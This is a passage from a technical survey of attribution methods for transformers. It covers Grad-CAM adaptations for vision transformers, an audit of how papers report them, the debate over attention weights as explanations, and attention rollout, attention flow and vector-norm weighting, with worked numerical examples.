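$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ik}} = 0 \quad \text{for every patch } i \text{ and entry } k.$$

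All the weights $\alpha_k$ are then zero, and so is the map.

The simplest remedy is to use an earlier layer, where the patches can still influence the class token. The library's tutorial *vision transformers* recommends choosing a layer before the final attention step, and its example uses the output of the first LayerNorm in the last block. The patch vectors from this LayerNorm enter the attention computation as keys and values, so their gradients are generally not zero.

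We can work out from the block's equations what Grad-CAM computes at this point. A patch affects the class score through its value vector and through its key, which helps to set the attention weights. Averaging the gradient over the patches nearly removes the effect of the keys, because shifting all the keys by the same vector raises all the attention scores equally and leaves the weights unchanged. What remains is

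$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{196}\sum_h \big(W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\big)^{\top} g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the class token just after the attention step and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of $W_O$ that processes head $h$. The formula is exact if the class token gives no attention weight to itself.

The formula no longer contains the attention weights of the individual patches, so the map estimates what each patch would contribute if the class token attended to all patches equally. Suppose that, in a single head, the class token gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors raise the class score by 1 and 5 per unit of weight. Their contributions through the values are 0.9 and 0.5, but Grad-CAM in effect weights both patches by 0.5 and gives them 0.5 and 2.5. A patch that receives little attention from the class token can therefore score highest.

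Another remedy keeps the patch vectors from the end of the network and takes the channel weights from elsewhere. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes a version called Token-CAM, which applies the classifier's own weights $w_c$ to each patch vector after the final LayerNorm:

$$M^c(u,v) = \phi\big(w_c^{\top}F(:,u,v)\big).$$

Here $F(:,u,v)$ is the vector of the patch at grid position $(u,v)$ and $\phi$ is a post-processing function. This avoids the zero gradient. The stated reason for using these features is that the classifier operates in this space, but its only input is the class token's vector. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that the other tokens in the last layer are therefore not trained. Token-CAM works only to the extent that patch vectors happen to encode classes in the same way as the class token.

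Some models avoid the problem by classifying from an average over the patches. Users can also choose this for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. *CLIP is also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin et al., 2023) compared the average with the class token in CLIP's vision transformer. According to Wall and colleagues, Lin's team found that the average gave more complete and accurate localization, while the class token gave sharper maps that covered less of the object.

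### Six locations and two weightings

The first LayerNorm in the last block is only one place to take the features for Grad-CAM. In August 2026, Wall and colleagues listed six possible places in every block.

| Location | What the user records | Size in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{F}_1$ | Token vectors after the first LayerNorm, before attention | 197 × 768 |
| $\mathcal{F}_2$ | Attention weights of each head | 12 × 197 × 197 |
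| $\mathcal{F}_3$ | Output of each head, before $W_O$ | 12 × 197 × 64 |
| $\mathcal{F}_4$ | Token vectors after the second LayerNorm | 197 × 768 |
| $\mathcal{F}_5$ | Output of the feed-forward layer, before the residual addition | 197 × 768 |
| $\mathcal{F}_6$ | Output of the block | 197 × 768 |

They expect the later locations to match image regions less well, because attention has mixed the tokens by then. They describe $\mathcal{F}_1$ as free of such mixing, but this is true only within the current block. In the twelfth block, the vectors at $\mathcal{F}_1$ have already been through eleven rounds of attention.

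The attention weights at $\mathcal{F}_2$ need different handling because they form a matrix with one entry for each pair of tokens. The usual solution is to keep only the class token's row, which contains the weight the class token gives to each patch. Each head then yields one 14 × 14 map, and Grad-CAM treats the heads as channels.

The second choice concerns the gradient. The recipe above averages it over the patches, and the alternative uses the gradient at the class token alone:

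$$\hat\alpha_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{\mathrm{CLS},k}} .$$

The class token's gradient doesn't vanish at the end of the network, so this weighting gives a map even there. After the final LayerNorm, the gradient equals $w_c$, and the result is Token-CAM. The average can also include the class token. *LeGrad* (2024), which uses Grad-CAM as a baseline, reports slightly better results on ViT-B with the class token included and treats both options as valid.

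When the features are separate for each head, the user must also decide whether to add up the heads before or after applying the ReLU. If a patch scores 3 in one head and −2 in another, adding first gives 1, while applying the ReLU to each head first gives 3.

With 12 blocks, 6 locations and 2 weightings, a single image and class already have

$$12 \times 6 \times 2 = 144$$

maps. The two ways of combining heads at $\mathcal{F}_2$ and $\mathcal{F}_3$ add another 48. Five of the 144 are blank, because in the last block the patch average is zero everywhere except at $\mathcal{F}_1$.

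Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, while others highlighted the background or looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. One photograph can't establish which location is best, and they don't claim that it does, but it shows that an author who can choose freely among the maps can probably find one that looks convincing.

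The score to differentiate is a further choice. For CLIP, Lin and colleagues use the class probability after the softmax, which Simonyan and colleagues had avoided because it also depends on the other classes. Lin and colleagues want that dependence, since it makes the classes compete. With only two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s^c}{\partial A} = s^c(1-s^c)\,\frac{\partial (Y^c - Y^{c'})}{\partial A},$$

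where $Y^c$ and $Y^{c'}$ are the scores and $s^c$ is the probability of class $c$. Apart from a positive factor, this is the same contrast between a target and a foil that Yin and Neubig use for text.

### Multiplying attention weights by their gradients

A separate family of methods goes by the name Grad-CAM but leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient. Within one head, the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to the weight $a_{ij}$ is

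$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j ,$$

which is how much the output would change if token $i$ took slightly more from token $j$. The product $a_{ij}\,\partial f/\partial a_{ij}$ is then a first-order estimate of what would be lost if we cut this connection and put nothing in its place. In other words, it's Gradient×Input with the attention weights as the input. The estimate treats each weight as adjustable on its own, although the softmax ties them together, and it doesn't explain why the weight is large or small.

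Such maps are especially common for models that combine images and text. Many of these models contain *cross-attention*, in which the text tokens supply the queries and the image patches supply the keys and values. The attention table has one row per text token and one column per patch, so it links words to places in the image. The output vectors correspond to text tokens, so they can't be reshaped into an image. Grad-CAM can therefore be applied in such a block only to the attention table or to the incoming image vectors.

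Tiong and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, a system that answers questions about images, write the rule out in full. It sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies each attention weight by its remaining gradient, adds up the products over the text tokens and averages over the $H$ heads. Patch $i$ gets the score

$$r_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h,\,j} a^{(h)}_{ji}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial a^{(h)}_{ji}}\Big),$$

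where $s$ is the similarity of image and text and $a^{(h)}_{ji}$ is the weight that text token $j$ gives to patch $i$ in head $h$. Suppose a word gives two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.1, with gradients of −1 and 2. The rule scores them 0 and 0.2. Grad-CAM's averaging, with the head as the channel, would give both patches the mean gradient of 0.5 and so score them 0.3 and 0.05, which reverses their order.

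The best-known example is older. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, introduced an image-text model called ALBEF, and the inventor of Grad-CAM is one of the co-authors. ALBEF encodes the image with a 12-block vision transformer and the text with 6 blocks, then fuses the two in 6 more blocks with cross-attention. It produces two scores for how well an image and a text fit together, and Li and colleagues made a Grad-CAM map from each:

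- The *contrastive score* compares the class tokens of the image and the text before fusion. Its map uses the self-attention in the last block of the image encoder.
- The *matching score* comes from the fused representation. Its map uses the cross-attention in the third fusion block, which they describe as specialized in grounding, or linking words to image regions. The map averages over the heads and the words.

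They tested the maps on RefCOCO+, where the task is to find the object that a phrase such as "girl with black tank" describes. The model had seen images with matching texts but no boxes around objects. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on the validation set and two test sets:

| Method | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 34.29 | 36.91 | 33.56 |
| ALBEF, contrastive score | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
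| ALBEF, matching score | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

These gains are large, but they are stronger evidence for ALBEF than for the attribution rule. The earlier methods used weaker text representations, and a separate detector proposed the candidate boxes, so the maps only had to rank them. The two ALBEF rows also differ in the score, the kind of attention and the part of the network, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference in their results.

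Skipping the average over words gives a separate map for each word. Wall and colleagues did this with BLIP, another image-text model, for the caption "A dog on a white bed", but used Grad-CAM's averaging to get one weight per head. The maps changed with both the word and the layer. In the later layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or disappeared as their gradients approached zero. The gradients vanish as they did in the image classifier, because the matching score comes from the text's class token. Taking the head weights from the class token's gradient avoids the problem here too.

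### What published papers report

Because so many maps are possible, a reader needs to know which one an author used. Wall and colleagues checked how often papers make this clear. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for work since 2021 that mentions both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept papers from three open sources: the CVF repository of computer vision conference papers, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*. From about 550 candidates, they selected by hand the 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer, then read and coded them all.

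| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or related methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or a transformer adaptation that the paper follows | 26 |
| A transformer adaptation that the paper cites without saying it uses it | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 |
| No source at all | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 describe distinct adaptations, six using token features and seven using attention maps. The other 13 papers each follow one of these adaptations. Eight follow ALBEF and three follow Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), who take the class token in the last attention layer as the feature map.

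Even some of these 13 are hard to reproduce. Xue and colleagues, who classify lung nodules, average the gradient over the entries of each token, which gives one weight per token instead of one per channel. Taken literally, their formula then sums the weighted token vectors into a single vector with no spatial positions, and Wall and colleagues found no full explanation of how this vector becomes a heatmap.

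The audit covers only certain venues, and its definitions are broad. "Grad-CAM" includes variants such as Score-CAM, and "vision transformer" includes designs such as Swin that restrict attention to local windows. Wall and colleagues coded the papers themselves and had to infer many details from incomplete descriptions. Some of their counts don't quite match. For example, the main text has eight papers following ALBEF, but a list in the supplement has thirteen.

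The audit measures reporting, not faithfulness, so the explanations in the 101 papers are not necessarily bad. Many authors may have run well-defined code and cited only the 2016 paper. In 135 of the 175 papers, the maps serve only as illustrations, where a missing detail does limited harm. Missing details matter more for the 23 papers that build the map into their method and the 17 that use it for quantitative analysis.

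### The case for using it

Grad-CAM takes little compute. Selvaraju and colleagues note that it needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. At the usual location in ViT-B/16, the backward pass goes through only part of the last block. By comparison, making an occlusion map by covering one patch at a time takes 196 extra forward passes.

It can also do well in faithfulness tests. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They ran deletion and insertion tests and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. To remove a patch, they blocked attention to it instead of painting over it. These are some of the results on 116 test scans:

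| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention and gradients across layers. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient without averaging, so at the usual location it would keep the patch-specific attention weights that Grad-CAM loses. But HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, so losing those weights may matter less in practice than the two-patch example suggests. The article doesn't say which layer or location its Grad-CAM uses, though the code is public.

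This result may not generalize, because the classifier was right only 57% of the time and the study covers one task. The result also depended heavily on how patches were removed. With black patches instead of blocked attention, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being given the class to explain. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the classes, its deletion score worsened to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for the plain attention weights of the last layer. Cheng et al. also show an example in which Grad-CAM misses the target objects entirely.

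Grad-CAM on token vectors is a **port with choices**. The 2016 formula still applies, but the user has to choose which of the network's arrays to treat as the feature map and which gradients set the weights. Using the class token's gradient fits this grade slightly less well, because it replaces the average over positions with the gradient of a single token that has no position.

The attention-times-gradient maps are mainly an adaptation of Gradient×Input, which also required design choices. Calling them Grad-CAM obscures that they omit the step that turns gradients into channel weights.

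## Attention rollout and attention flow

The simplest saliency map for a transformer shows its attention weights, without using gradients. The network computes these weights anyway, and because they are non-negative and sum to 1, they look like shares of importance. Researchers were already interpreting attention weights this way in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, but by 2019 they disagreed about whether the practice made sense.

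### The dispute over raw attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly tested a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model uses that average to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

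They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well the attention weights agreed with each word's gradient size and leave-one-out effect. Across their datasets, the average correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

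Next they changed the attention weights of a trained model and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the largest possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the altered weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. One exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few highly indicative words seem to determine the prediction, and changing the weights did change it.

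Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights for one text at a time, so they did not show that any single model would produce the alternative weights. A yes-or-no classifier also combines a text's tokens into one number, and an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it's no surprise that many weightings produce the same number.

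Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the same models with every word weighted equally. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, hardly moved (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped these datasets, since attention that a model doesn't need can't show whether attention explains anything.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On short film reviews the weights came out much the same each time. On the diabetes records they varied a good deal for patients without the disease, so large differences there are less impressive.
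- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On IMDB it scored 0.905 with the borrowed weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained one whole model to imitate the original predictions while keeping its attention far from the original. This worked, although the weights differed less than when Jain and Wallace altered each text separately. As borrowed weights on IMDB, the adversary's scored only 0.700.

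The borrowed weights show that trained attention carries information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM used those words in proportion to their weights, as faithfulness requires. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter separate plausible explanations from faithful ones and say that the adversarial results should give pause to anyone who wants the one true explanation.

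The adversary drew criticism too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model trained to repeat the original's mistakes will tend to pick up similar patterns, and therefore similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the procedure failed to produce weights that differed from the original's on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. How much attention can vary seems to depend on the task.

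### Rollout

Jain and Wallace also tried a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that a BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer, so a weight on the fifth vector isn't really a weight on the fifth word. A transformer has this problem in every block after the first.

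Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore trace the weights back to the input. They treat the network as a graph with one node per token and layer, and with the attention weights on the edges between neighbouring layers. The residual connection needs edges too. Let $W_\ell$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, and $X_\ell$ the token vectors that enter the layer. If attention did nothing but average these vectors, the layer would compute

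$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + W_\ell X_\ell = (I + W_\ell)\,X_\ell .$$

Each row of $I + W_\ell$ sums to 2, and halving it gives weights that sum to 1 again:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I .$$

*Attention rollout* reads each weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. A path through the network then carries the product of its weights, and all the paths between an output token and an input token add up. Matrix multiplication does exactly this sum:

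$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in output token $i$, and every row sums to 1. For a vision transformer, the user takes the class token's row and arranges the patch entries on the 14 × 14 grid. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers towards human attention patterns, still extracts its maps this way, on the grounds that the last layer's weights alone may misrepresent what has accumulated in the class token.

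A network with two tokens and two layers is small enough to calculate by hand. Let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing in the identity matrix gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the top layer, the first token's raw attention weights are 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on the second token. Rollout gives the first input token $0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.2 = 0.585$ and the second $0.55 \times 0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.415$. This reverses the order of the raw weights, mainly because the residual connections keep so much of the first token in its own position.

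### Flow

*Attention flow* uses the same graph but treats the weights as capacities. The score of input token $j$ is the largest amount that can flow between it and the output token without exceeding the capacity of any edge. The flow into each intermediate node must equal the flow out of it.

A single path can carry no more than its narrowest edge. In the example there are two paths to each input token, one through each token of the middle layer, and they share no edges, so the scores are

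$$\min(0.55, 0.9) + \min(0.45, 0.2) = 0.75, \qquad \min(0.55, 0.1) + \min(0.45, 0.8) = 0.55 .$$

| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, top layer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rollout | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Flow | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Flow, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.577 | 0.423 |

In deeper networks the paths share edges with limited capacity, so computing attention flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm. A token's flow is never smaller than its rollout score, because the proportional split that rollout computes also stays within every edge's capacity.

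Flow takes far more computation than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put rollout on the order of $dn^2$ steps and flow on the order of $d^2n^4$. The rollout figure fits computing a single row, which is all a class-token map requires. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, the formulas give about 470,000 steps for rollout and 217 billion for flow. When flow takes too long, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* skipping or merging layers and grouping tokens, which gives a rougher answer.

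Showing a transformer's raw attention weights is a **port with choices**, since the user has to pick a layer and decide what to do with the heads. Rollout and flow are **new rules**, because there is no formula for combining several layers in the method of reading weights from a single one, and Abnar and Zuidema had to justify one.

### The verb-number experiment

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model, which has a class token and no causal mask, was right 96% of the time.

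As a reference they used *blank-out*, a leave-one-out test on the probability of the correct answer, with a placeholder for unknown words in place of the missing token. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the class token's weights on 2,000 test sentences. These are the averages by layer:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
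| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow score 0.71 and 0.70, far better than the 0.29 for raw weights. In the examples that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, the raw weights of the upper layers were almost uniform, so they gave little information about individual tokens.

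The raw weights of the first layer (first column) reach 0.69, practically the same as rollout over all six layers, so on this task a user could have done nearly as well without computing rollout. Tokens haven't mixed yet in the first layer, so its weights do refer to words. With input gradients as the reference, the first layer's raw weights score 0.53, full rollout 0.54 and full flow 0.61, so flow keeps an advantage there.

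The gains nearly disappear on a larger model. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, Abnar and Zuidema compared the last layer's scores with input gradients on 100 sentences and found correlations of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a spread of about 0.2 between sentences. All three methods' scores are nearly unrelated to the gradients. Gradients have faults too, so we can't tell from the disagreement whether the attention scores or the gradients are wrong.

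They also masked a pronoun in each of two sentences and tested whether BERT's attention favored the person whose gender matched the pronoun it predicted. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", both rollout and flow were consistent with the prediction. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow was.

A null result from attention flow is hard to interpret. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues later used flow to study why translation models sometimes drop a "not" (*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, 2021). They traced it from the decoder, which writes the translation, back to the source words and found no deficiency that could explain the omissions. They conclude that the omissions aren't simply caused by a lack of transferred information. That may be right, but flow measures how much could pass through the attention weights and doesn't measure what the vectors contained.

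### What the graph leaves out

Sarpong and Commey describe rollout as one of the two attribution methods that have become standard for transformers. It is simple because it ignores much of the transformer. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes it as a simplified model that keeps the attention weights, represents the residual connections by identity matrices and drops the rest. Several of these simplifications can change the ranking of the tokens.

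**The residual share.** The factor of 0.5 comes from making the rows sum to 1, and nobody measured it. In a real block the residual vector may be much longer than the attention output, or shorter. If attention's share is $\alpha$ instead of one half, each layer's matrix becomes $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha W_\ell$, and the second token's score in the worked example is

$$1.1\,\alpha - 0.54\,\alpha^2 .$$

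At $\alpha = 0.1$ this gives 0.10, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ it gives 0.55. Once attention's share passes about 0.68, the second token overtakes the first. An equal split also quickly reduces the weight of the path that uses only residual connections, which falls to $0.5^{12}$, or 1/4096, after 12 layers.

Averaging across heads weights every head equally. If one head attends only to the first token and another only to the second, their average is 0.5 for each token, even if the output matrix $W_O$ almost cancels one of the heads. Abnar and Zuidema offer a single-head version that uses one head's weights in one layer and the combined heads in all the layers below, which they justify by noting that the network mixes the heads' outputs after each attention step. Metzger and colleagues nevertheless got interpretable results by following one head number through all the layers, and they say that heads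 tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer. This is a little surprising, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

**Value vectors and feed-forward layers.** The derivation uses the token vectors where the transformer has value vectors, so a large attention weight counts in full even when the value vector is close to zero. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, cites a measurement by Clark and colleagues that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence. Rollout counts all of that attention as importance, which may be why Kancharla's rollout maps favoured punctuation and the class token. Weighting attention by the vectors it carries addresses this. The graph also omits the feed-forward layers, which can amplify or erase what attention brought in.

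The rollout formula contains no class score. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout estimates what contributes to the class token regardless of which class the model predicts. For the photograph of a dog and a cat, it therefore gives the same map for "boxer" and "tiger cat". All its scores are also non-negative, so the scores for "thin" and "superb" in the review sentence can differ in size but not in sign. The definition of attribution used here requires a chosen output, so rollout meets it only when class information is added, as in methods that combine attention maps with class gradients.

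**Causal masking.** In a model that generates text, early tokens are visible to all later ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both methods towards the start of the text. The bias can be extreme even when attention is uniform. If each of three tokens attends equally to every token visible to it, rollout for the last token gives the first, second and third tokens scores of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 after two layers, and 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 after twelve. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it as rollout traces back through the layers stays there.

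Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how much of the input each token can attend to. To do this for flow, Metzger and colleagues propose dividing each token's flow by a number that depends on its position, chosen so that every token should get the same score in a network with equal capacities everywhere.

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

One attempt to put attention flow on firmer ground comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ of players can achieve, player $i$ receives

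$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders in which the $n$ players can join and $P_i^\pi$ is the group already present when $i$ arrives. A player who never adds anything gets zero, players who always add the same amount get equal shares, and the shares sum to the total. For attribution, the players are tokens. Redundant tokens, which leave-one-out misses, get equal, non-zero shares.

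Computing exact Shapley values normally requires trying every subset of tokens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claim in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flow gives these values with a manageable amount of computation, as long as the players all come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow. They assume in their proof that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, since tokens in the same layer have no edges between them.

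Metzger and colleagues reject this assumption, because tokens without a direct connection can still compete for capacity further along. This happens in the worked example. Alone, the first input token can carry 0.75 and the second 0.55. Together they can carry only 1, because the edges at the output token have capacities of 0.55 and 0.45. The first token therefore adds 0.75 if it joins first and $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$ if it joins second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The second token's is 0.4. Running the algorithm once on the whole network doesn't reliably produce these values either, because every split from 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.25 reaches the maximum of 1, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

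Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by computing each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the flows Shapley values by construction, a correspondence they call trivial. The same definition would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, including rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say cannot be Shapley values. In the example, it also sets the total payoff at 1.3, which is more than the network can carry.

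Even a sound proof would concern total flow, which isn't the quantity most users want to explain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they think it reflects the model's confidence. It can't reflect confidence in a classifier that reads a single class token. The capacities at that token sum to 1, and rollout's proportional split already uses them all, so the total flow is 1 for every input. Dividing this constant fairly among the tokens doesn't explain the class score.

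### Rollout in deep networks

Multiplying many attention matrices tends to make their rows alike. In July 2026 Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this with the classical theory of Markov chains. They measure how much the rows of a matrix $P$ differ by the *Dobrushin coefficient*,

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}| ,$$

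which is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have nothing in common. In the two-token example $\kappa(A_1) = 0.7$, $\kappa(A_2) = 0.3$ and $\kappa(R) = 0.21$, their product. For larger matrices the product is only an upper limit.

Their main theorem says what a small coefficient means. If $v$ is the average of the $n$ rows of $R$, then

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R).$$

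When $\kappa(R)$ is close to 0, every row is close to $v$, so rollout assigns nearly the same scores for every output token. The class token's map, for example, would look like the map for any background patch.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficients below belong to the rollout matrix averaged over the test set, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in age that the model explains:

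| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.698 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.689 |

The differences between rows all but disappear with depth, while the predictions stay about equally good.

The residual connection slows the convergence. Biccari and colleagues show that $\kappa(A_\ell) \le \tfrac12(1 + \kappa(W_\ell))$. In October 2026, Rola worked out that the two sides are equal exactly when, in at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention differs most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Both layers of the worked example have $\kappa(W_\ell) = 0.4$, so the upper bound is 0.7. Layer 1 meets the condition and reaches the bound. In layer 2, the first token gives itself 0.1 and receives 0.5 from the second, so adding the identity matrix cancels part of the difference between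 the rows, and $\kappa(A_2)$ is only 0.3.

Rola tested the condition on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. The condition held among the image patches in 24,566 of 24,576 image-layer combinations, compared with 64% for ViT-B/16. But the product of the limits over all layers, averaged over the images, was five to thirty times the coefficient of DINOv2's averaged rollout. Real products of attention matrices lose their differences faster than the layer-by-layer limits imply.

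For the largest DINOv2 model Rola tested, with 24 layers, the coefficient of the averaged rollout is 0.0022. If the network mixed its tokens as rollout assumes, all its patch vectors would end up almost the same. But they must differ, because other researchers use them to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel. Rola concludes that the parts rollout omits must keep the patches distinct. These include the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and DINOv2's learned weighting of the residual branch. This is stronger evidence against the simplified model than the low correlations on DistilBERT, because it doesn't rely on gradients as a reference.

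The common row $v$ can still contain information. In the age-prediction models, training raised its distance from a uniform distribution from 0.018 to between 0.13 and 0.16. It is much less certain that $v$ ranks the measurements by importance. Biccari and colleagues compared it with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their top six measurements, depending on model depth, but the rank correlation over all 72 measurements was close to zero. The comparison covers only one group of patients and three training runs per depth, and Biccari and colleagues advise against treating rollout scores as faithful attributions.

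## Weighting attention by the vectors it carries

A large attention weight moves little information if the vector it multiplies is almost zero, so Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the weight and the vector together. For a single head, let $f(x_j) = W_O v_j$ be token $j$'s value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the vectors $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the contribution of token $j$ is the length of its term:

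$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\| .$$

Two tokens with made-up vectors are enough to reverse the order given by the weights:

| Token | Attention weight | $f(x_j)$ | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.9 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| superb | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |

The vectors point in the same direction, so their lengths add up to the output's length of 0.59, and "superb" supplies 0.5 of that, or 85%. When a block has several heads, the method sums each token's vectors across the heads before taking the length. If the vectors from two heads cancel, they add nothing to that length, whereas rollout's average still counts both heads.

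Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Separator tokens had large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to the separator when the other tokens carry no information useful to it. Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

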